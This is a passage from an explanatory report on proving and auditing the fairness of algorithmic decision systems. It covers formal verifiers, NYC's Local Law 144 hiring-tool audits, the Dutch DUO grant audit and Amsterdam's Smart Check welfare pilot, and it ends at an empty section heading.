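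The strict formula therefore has a fairly narrow use. If a protected attribute has no legitimate role in a decision, the developer can usually delete it, which makes a proof unnecessary. If it does have a legitimate role, as sex does in some medical decisions, the formula forbids using it even when doing so may be right. A proof is most informative when the attribute is hard to delete, as in a written job application, where names, pronouns and hobbies can all reveal the applicant's sex.

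Ma and colleagues also consider a looser definition of "alike", in which similar people may differ slightly in other attributes, for example by a few years of age. This makes it harder to satisfy the property just by deleting the protected attribute. But no useful model can satisfy this version everywhere if inputs such as income vary continuously. A lender who approves some people and refuses others has a cut-off somewhere, and two nearly identical applicants can fall on either side of it. Researchers can prove the looser property only for limited regions of the input space, such as the inputs close to a particular person's.

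### Proofs about groups

A proof of group fairness can detect the postcode problem because it compares the model's approval rates for each group. To calculate those rates, the verifier needs to know how common each kind of applicant is. That information comes from a population model, a mathematical description of the people the system will assess, which serves as Wing's D.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, the first verifier for fairness properties. In the paper's introductory example, an employer uses a program to hire people who went to a top-five college or who have enough experience to make up for a lower-ranked one. The program does not use ethnicity as an input. In the population model, experience averages ten years, and minority applicants went to colleges ranked five places lower than they otherwise would have. FairSquare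 proved that the minority's hiring rate was less than 90% of the rate for everyone else. When the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 90%.

FairSquare also divides the input space into boxes, but it adds up their probabilities. In the lender's example, the first round of splitting shows that the model refuses everyone in one of the four boxes. If applicants are spread evenly over the possible incomes and debts, that box contains a quarter of them, so the approval rate is between 0% and 75%. Further splitting narrows this to 12.5% in the west and 18% in the east. The verifier can stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to show whether the model meets the required ratio.

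Whether a model passes a fairness requirement can depend on the assumed population. If 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority are in the east, the lender approves 16.9% of majority applicants and 13.6% of minority applicants. The ratio is just above 0.80, so the model passes a requirement of 0.8. If the true shares are 90% and 10%, the ratio is 0.75 and the same model fails. Both calculations are correct, so a lender who wants to pass has a reason to assume the first population.

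Albarghouthi and colleagues found the same sensitivity in models trained on real income data. They combined 13 decision programs with three population models to make 39 problems, and required the selection rate for women to be more than 85% of the rate for men. FairSquare solved 32 problems within its time limits, proving fairness in 21 and unfairness in 11. One small decision tree was fair in a population where all attributes were independent, but unfair in two more realistic populations where they were correlated. Several decision trees were unfair even though none used sex as an input.

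They also repaired one of the unfair trees by giving it a 15% chance of changing a woman's low-salary decision to a high one. This made the tree fair in all three populations, and its accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%, but the random changes violate individual fairness.

Later tools are faster, sometimes because they prove less. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduced VeriFair, which draws random people from the population model and reports a result that is correct with high probability. It can handle large networks, but *CertiFair* (2022) points out that it gives no worst-case proof. Boetius and colleagues designed their verifier to give bounds that are certain to hold, and it takes less than a minute on problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. It does not account for rounding errors when the computer adds up the probabilities,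 though they believe others could close this gap.

### What researchers have certified so far

The networks in these studies are small. Those tested with FairSquare had at most two hidden neurons, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) found that FairSquare could not finish on any of the larger feed-forward networks in the paper's comparison. Language models are even harder to verify, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, too many to check one by one.

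Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, certified small language models that classify sentences. They turned records from the 1994 US census into sentences and trained the models to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so a small region around one word can also contain similar words. They trained the models to place "male", "female" and related words very close together. For each sentence, they then tried to prove that the prediction stayed the same throughout a region large enough to include all of those words.

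Chen and colleagues tested 50 sentences. They certified 90% of them for a model with eight transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up most language models), but only 12% for a model with ten blocks, although both models were 88% accurate. They can't tell whether the larger model is less fair or just harder to verify. Because they count a sentence as fair only if they have a proof, the 12% is a lower limit on how many sentences the model treats consistently.

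They also trained versions without any gender terms and listed the fairness score for these as "not applicable". As with postcodes, a model that is never given the word "female" could still treat women worse by using occupation or working hours as a proxy for gender.

These certificates also don't extend easily to chatbots. A classifier gives one of two labels, so a change in its answer is easy to detect. A chatbot that advises a man and a woman about their salaries may word every answer differently, so a researcher would have to define which differences in wording count as unequal treatment before proving anything.

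### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Most verifiers need the model's weights, which companies often want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its model without disclosing it. It then runs a verifier on the model and produces a cryptographic proof that each step was computed correctly, which an auditor can check against the commitment. The company can't swap in a different model later if it also has to prove that each decision came from the committed one.

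*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind called PANDA. For networks with 2.9 million parameters that recognize handwritten digits, PANDA took under six minutes to produce a proof of robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the answer. Checking the proof took about 10 to 14 seconds. PANDA's only fairness benchmark was a network for census data with layers of just eight and two neurons. That proof took 35 seconds to produce and 1.2 seconds to check. An earlier system, FairProof, took about twice as long to produce a proof for the same network and could not run on even the smallest of the digit networks.

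The larger figure is for robustness, but it suggests what may be possible for individual fairness, which has a similar mathematical form. The proofs apply to a version of the model with rounded numbers. The researchers tested the effect of the rounding but did not prove it harmless. To simplify the implementation, they ran variants of the cryptographic protocols without secrecy, and they estimate that adding it would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

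Other zero-knowledge systems certify a statistic, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, on a particular set of audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the provider already knows the audit data, the certified result may not hold on fresh data. The paper proposes using test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the provider should commit to a finished model before seeing the test data, and the auditor should collect new data for each audit. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under these conditions has the certified property, within a small margin of error, on the whole population that the test data came from. The guarantee does not cover users from a different population.

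### When people agree on the specification

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its Claude model had formally proved security properties of ordinary software, in this case 123 open-source libraries. The project was done with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Such work used to take experts years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

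According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 starting points for tests, inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). Hardly anyone would object to this specification. A bank, a hospital and a games company can all use the same proof because they all want a library that doesn't crash.

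Fairness has no widely accepted specification. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, argue that developers can implement an abstract ethical guideline only in a reduced form, under one chosen interpretation. A proof then applies to that interpretation. The verification specialists Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and assumptions. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes a similar point about TLA+, a popular language for checking software designs, since people must state a property before they can verify it.

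Proofs that are easier to produce could still improve arguments about fairness. The lender, its regulator and a tenants' group could each write down a definition and a population, and might then use a verifier to check which combinations the model satisfies. They would find that the postcode model satisfies the strict individual formula, passes the group test in one assumed city and fails it in another. They could then find out where applicants actually live, which would settle the disagreement about the population but not the one about the definition.

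## What can an outside audit show?

An outside audit can show how a system treated the people in the auditor's data, or how it responded to the inputs the auditor tried. How well the result generalizes to other people depends on the auditor's access to the system, how many people are in the data, and who chose them. Unlike a proof about a model, an audit can also cover decisions that people made with the model's help.

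Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish external auditors, whom the organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, who are not hired by the organisation. A hired auditor can settle the terms of access in a contract. A journalist may test a system without telling its owner, which protects their independence but usually means they see very little of the system.

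### What each level of access reveals

Suppose a chain of shops uses a model that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats women worse than men. With the lowest level of access, called black-box access, the auditor can only submit applications and read the scores. If a score drops when the auditor changes "Luke" to "Laura" and nothing else, the name caused the drop. The auditor can also test cases that haven't come up yet, such as an applicant returning to work after ten years of childcare. But invented applications don't reveal who really applies, or what score the chain requires for an interview.

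Decision records fill that gap. They might show that half of the men but only 40% of the women got an interview. They don't show why, because the auditor can't rerun last year's applications with different names. The records may also be incomplete, since the chain may have left out a month that made it look bad.

Access to the model's internals, such as its weights, code and training data, can help explain a gap. In an example from Cen and Alur, Facebook's news feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the training objective might have questioned that weighting earlier. However, the same data and code can produce very different models, so an auditor can't predict the finished model's behavior from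 these alone. Cen and Alur therefore treat queries to the finished model as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare querying the model to crash-testing a car. Having the weights as well is like also being able to inspect every part.

The last level is the surrounding organisation. An auditor can interview recruiters and read their instructions to learn where the chain sets its cut-off and whether anyone overrides the scores. The auditor can't learn this from queries, nor the developers' intent, which US law often takes into account. A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it, whatever access the auditor has.

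### New York's law on hiring tools

The best evidence on what audits achieve comes from New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

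The law does not specify what access the auditor should get. Most auditors work from decision records and calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group in the same category. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women move forward, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

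US regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for such figures, treating a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. Local Law 144 requires a measurement but does not specify a ratio the tool must meet, whether four-fifths or any other. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

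The measurement can miss a large gap between groups. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

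### What 200 applicants can show

Even a well-chosen ratio is uncertain when the sample is small. In the example with 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the standard way to find the uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − 0.4)/40 + (1 − 0.5)/50] = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

The 95% confidence interval for the logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.8) ± 1.96 × 0.158, which corresponds to ratios from about 0.59 to 1.09. The results for these 200 applicants are therefore consistent both with a tool that heavily favours men and with one that slightly favours women.

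An auditor who wants to tell rates of 50% and 40% apart needs a bigger sample. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the approximate number in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

A slightly more careful formula gives about 390. Smaller samples also produce false alarms. If a tool's true selection rate is 45% for both sexes and 100 people of each sex apply, chance alone will put the lower observed rate below four-fifths of the higher one in roughly one audit in seven.

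The city's rules mention "statistically significant" audits, but the department has never set a requirement for significance. Cen and Alur argue that the deeper problem is that a significance test can only reject the assumption it starts from. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, no amount of data can confirm compliance with statistical significance. The employer also has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, since a small sample is unlikely to overturn the presumption.

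The auditor could instead presume that the tool is biased and require the employer to show otherwise, for example by ruling out a ratio below 0.8. Selecting 45 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women would then not be enough, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.74 to 1.36. Selecting 180 of 400 in each group would be enough, because the interval runs from 0.86 to 1.17. The choice of presumption determines who is disadvantaged when there is little data, and New York's rules don't specify which one to use.

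### Too many groups to search

A tool can also seem to treat every group on the auditor's list fairly but be unfair to a group that isn't on it. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a model that selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else. The model selects half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately finds nothing wrong, even though the model rejects every Black woman.

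An audit under Local Law 144 would catch this case because the law requires results for combinations of race and sex. But these groups are smaller, so their selection rates vary more by chance. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 combinations, so 1,000 applicants spread evenly would leave about 71 people in each. If a tool's true selection rate were 45% for all 14 groups, the lowest group's observed rate would still typically be around 0.63 times the highest group's. The rules also let auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, which often removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

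Adding age, disability and other protected attributes quickly multiplies the number of groups to check. If every subset of 18 attributes defines a group, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, groups. An auditor also can't require equal treatment for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the group of people it got wrong. The auditor has to choose a class of reasonably simple groups and search it for the worst case.

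Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts better than guessing when no rule is perfect. An auditor looking for such a group is in effect trying to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the rule "disabled women over 50" predicts rejection better than guessing, it also describes a group that the model treats differently. Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of rule, so auditors should not expect a fast method that always finds the mistreated group.

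Finding mistreated groups may usually be easier than it is in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to search for such groups in a dataset on crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained models that treated the groups about equally and still made useful predictions. A later paper, *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024), shows that even when the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the problem stays hard for groups defined by any cut-off on a weighted sum of attributes, though it gives a method with guarantees for a narrower class. An auditor can therefore directly check any mistreated group that a practical search finds, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence.

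### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but the law doesn't always apply to that software, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a compliance rate.

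At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% is not an estimate of how many hiring tools discriminate, because an audit with many small groups will often contain a low ratio by chance, as the 14-group example shows. The 116 audits also aren't independent. Several employers posted reports with identical figures for the same vendor's tools, possibly because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues call these reports "silent duplicates". A job applicant who reads a company's audit often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that company.

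Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when historical records are too scarce, and the department requires only an explanation of where it came from. Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data and 9% did not make the source clear. In one audit with test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Neither result necessarily reflects how the tool treats people. The cryptographic certificates that other researchers have proposed would not help, because they would certify a calculation even if its data were meaningless.

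Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio compares a group with the most selected group, so by definition it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because one firm chose its comparison group differently. Readers would struggle to notice such problems, partly because some audits presented their results in a reassuring way. One dashboard based entirely on test data marked every result green for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

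### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. This affected 83% of the audits. In several, the people left out far outnumbered those included. The city forbids auditors from guessing the missing details from names or other clues.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Let x be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of them belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie between two limits:

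selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

The lower limit is what a group's selection rate would be if the tool had rejected all the missing people, and the upper limit is what it would be if the tool had selected all of them. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Take the same 100 men and 100 women, with 50 and 40 selected, and add 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. The men's rate stays at 50% throughout. The table gives the women's range if all 50 are women, and if the 50 have the same mix of sexes as everyone else:

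| Who the 50 missing applicants are | Women's lowest rate | Women's highest rate | Range of the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 40/150 = 27% | 90/150 = 60% | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| 25 women, 25 men | 40/125 = 32% | 65/125 = 52% | 0.64 to 1.04 |

The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore consistent with a much bigger gap, or with no gap. (An upper value above 1 means women would become the most selected group.) Across the real audits, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second.

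Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants to a real company won't all belong to one group. But the second assumption, that people who withhold their race are just like those who state it, may be too mild, since the researchers' reading of earlier work suggested this was unlikely. The two percentages show how many published ratios would still be reliable if the missing data were unfavorable to the employer, not how many tools are unfair.

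Auditors could narrow the range without learning anything about anyone's sex or race. The employer knows how many of the 50 missing applicants it selected, but the law doesn't require the auditor to report that number. If the employer selected 20, at most 30 of them can be rejected women and at most 20 can be selected women. With the men's rate still at 50%, the range shrinks to between 0.62 and 1.

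### Why a missing audit proves nothing

All of these figures come from employers who published an audit, and most employers didn't. In the autumn of 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

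The study's main argument is that nobody can know whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent the notice by email, or posted the report where the students didn't find it. It might have paid for an audit and kept the results private. Or it might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, since the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can buy the same software and disagree about whether the law applies to them. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't.

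Wright and colleagues call this public ignorance "null compliance". It also casts doubt on the published audits. In the reports they collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

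Employers have a financial reason not to publish bad results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a discrimination case for much more money. The tools with published ratios are therefore not a fair sample of the hiring tools in use, although none of this proves that bad results are missing, since interviews with auditors can't establish how often employers withhold them.

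### Enforcement, and the case for the law

A regulator with the power to demand documents could resolve some of these doubts. New York City's regulator mostly waited for complaints, and the New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement record for July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective". The regulator had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the regulator. The regulator agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations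 of their tools.

The 17 problems concern whether employers followed the law's requirements, so they don't show that 17 tools were biased. But two official reviewers can evidently reach very different conclusions from the same documents, even when the rules mostly require a few ratios and dates.

The law has still had some benefits. Before it, outsiders had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Because it made some employers publish their audits, there is now a public dataset from 116 of them, and critics can describe the law's faults in detail. It has also created a market for auditors, who are gaining experience that other cities could draw on. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is inside companies, where managers have to find out what their tools do and whether they need them. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts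 Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

That may or may not help applicants. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so nobody can tell whether the people who replaced the software are fairer. To answer part of this question, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further than New York by regulating outcomes as well as paperwork. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the state's amended Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

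### Auditing without ethnicity data

The missing-data problem is worse for auditors in many European countries, because privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity and the organisation may have none. Auditors in the Netherlands worked around this lack of data when they examined DUO, the agency that pays student grants.

Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who only pretended to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023 it gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. Staff then reviewed the list by hand and chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit. The score did not use nationality or ethnicity.

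Journalists noticed that the students who contested DUO's decisions mostly had a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) recounts that early inquiries had to rely on surnames and estimates. The consultancy PwC used statistics for whole postcodes but could not reach a firm conclusion. DUO then asked the national statistics office, which has records of where residents and their parents were born, to calculate totals for groups of students. The office released no data on individuals and no totals for groups of fewer than ten people, so the auditors never learned any student's origin.

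*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the Dutch algorithm-testing foundation Algorithm Audit, reports results for about 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014. Students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be selected by hand for a home visit, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. The score was correlated with migration background through its inputs, since these students were more often in lower vocational education and lived closer to their parents.

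An auditor with access only to the algorithm would have found the disparity of 2.0 but missed the larger one that arose when staff used the scores. Even among students with a high-risk score, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. DUO's instructions may have caused the larger disparity, for example by exempting student residences from visits, but Algorithm Audit did not investigate the cause.

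The totals also could not show whether students with a non-European background broke the rules more often. DUO found more violations among them, but it had also investigated them more. Only a random sample of students could separate these two explanations, and DUO's samples were too small. The 3.0 is a comparison of false positive shares (wrongly visited students among all students in a group), because nobody knows how many of the unvisited students were following the rules. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, two months before the statistics office delivered its totals, and announced €61 million in compensation that year.

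Few auditors can get help from a statistics office. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, therefore went back to the DUO data to see what they could have found without one. Their program starts with all students in one cluster and splits it in two by the students' characteristics. It then keeps splitting whichever cluster has the most variation in who counts as high risk, and stops when another split would make the clusters too small. The researchers set aside a fifth of the students to test whether the differences between clusters were real.

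The program returned three clusters. In one, with 35,042 students, 50% were high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. Students in this cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The researchers brought in the official totals only after the clustering, and used them to estimate that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two.

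So the program identified roughly the right people without any data on origin. Its task was easy because it formed its clusters from the same three characteristics that DUO had used to calculate the scores. Without the official totals, an auditor would have known only that DUO was suspicious of vocational students who lived near their parents, and would have had to guess that ethnicity was involved. Holstege and colleagues offer the method as a starting point for human experts, who still have to judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination. The clusters are also a crude proxy for non-European background. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the students with that background were in the other two clusters, so an agency that compensated only the flagged cluster would have left most of them out.

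## Why did Amsterdam's welfare model pass its fairness test and then fail its pilot?

The model passed on a single measure of fairness, using old applications, after the city had adjusted it to close a gap found in an earlier test. In the pilot it scored new applications, flagged too many of them, and made mistakes about different groups than before. The excess flags have a fairly clear explanation, but the change in the direction of the bias doesn't, and some of that change may have been chance.

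Amsterdam checked its welfare model for bias before the model affected any applicants, so the case shows what careful checking can miss. DUO, by contrast, used its risk score for years before anyone measured its effect on students with a migration background.

### What the city wanted

Dutch officials had reason to be careful after the childcare benefits scandal, which came to light in 2019. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

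Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. A caseworker in the city checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much must repay the excess, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

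The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up separate contributions from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

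### Four measures, two answers

The journalists at Lighthouse Reports later obtained the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, among all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, among all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
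| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, among those flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The last row shows the opposite pattern because the base rates differ. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who did not warrant investigation, which is 53% for Dutch and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. By the city's labels, 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data did warrant investigation, and a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more often correct.

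The city chose to equalize the false positive share because its officials wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they considered it too much a measure of the model's efficiency. As in the DUO audit, the false positive share also had the advantage of needing no data on people who were not flagged.

But the false positive share doesn't account for how many people in each group had nothing wrong with their applications. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to exactly 13.70%, the model would have passed the city's measure but still flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, against 26% of the Dutch ones. Those non-Dutch applicants could therefore have been about 30% more likely than their Dutch counterparts to face an investigator.

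The data behind these figures are somewhat uncertain. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The journalists could not rule out wrong or invented numbers, though they saw no sign of any. More worryingly, the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Its new results for the adjusted model also differed from its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall picture was the same. Because the totals cover one characteristic at a time, nobody can use them to check how the model treated combined groups, such as women with a migration background.

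### How the model passed

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

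To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. Everyone else gets the reverse weights, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western nationalities, which also brings those totals to 50. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that correlate with nationality.

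However, reweighting doesn't correct any labels. The new weights might roughly cancel out the bias if past investigators had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, but if the difference was real, they would keep the model from learning it. The developers could not tell from the training data which was the case.

By the city's measure, the model now treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally, with nearly the same false positive share for both groups. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last edited in September 2025, still lists this advantage but now marks the algorithm as out of use.

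Passing the fairness test was weaker evidence of fairness than it looked, because the city seems to have judged the correction on the same applications that had revealed the problem. A developer who adjusts a model until it passes a test has partly fitted it to that test. The correction also targeted only nationality. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

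Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model could still treat smaller groups, such as migrant women, unfairly after reweighting. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts criticizes such corrections more generally in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, a Cursor article about Weerts's report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts argues that developers can satisfy a fairness constraint in "a billion ways", many of which have little to do with its purpose.

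### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the adjusted model, this time with real consequences. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The city's account is milder. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and apparently better performance, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance. They may rest on different comparisons, and the sources disagree on whether there was a human baseline. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the MIT Technology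 Review article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Only the second arrangement would have let the city compare the model with human reviewers on the same applicants.

Both accounts of bias can be right, because Lighthouse Reports describes a gap in the pilot data and the city was unsure whether that gap would last. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 112 of the men (14%) and 137 of the women (17%). The women's rate is 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.97 to 1.54, which just includes 1, or no difference. The real group sizes and error rates may have given stronger or weaker evidence of bias. Lighthouse Reports gives no significance tests, so the 22% gap is a warning sign rather than proof that the model was biased against women.

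Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not exclude unintended discrimination with certainty. In effect, he presumed the model was biased until someone showed otherwise, whereas many hiring audits presume in the employer's favour. His presumption is a defensible way to treat people who depend on welfare, but no pilot, however large, can provide certainty. A future model would therefore need a more realistic standard, such as a maximum acceptable gap between groups and a sample big enough to detect it.

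### Why the results changed

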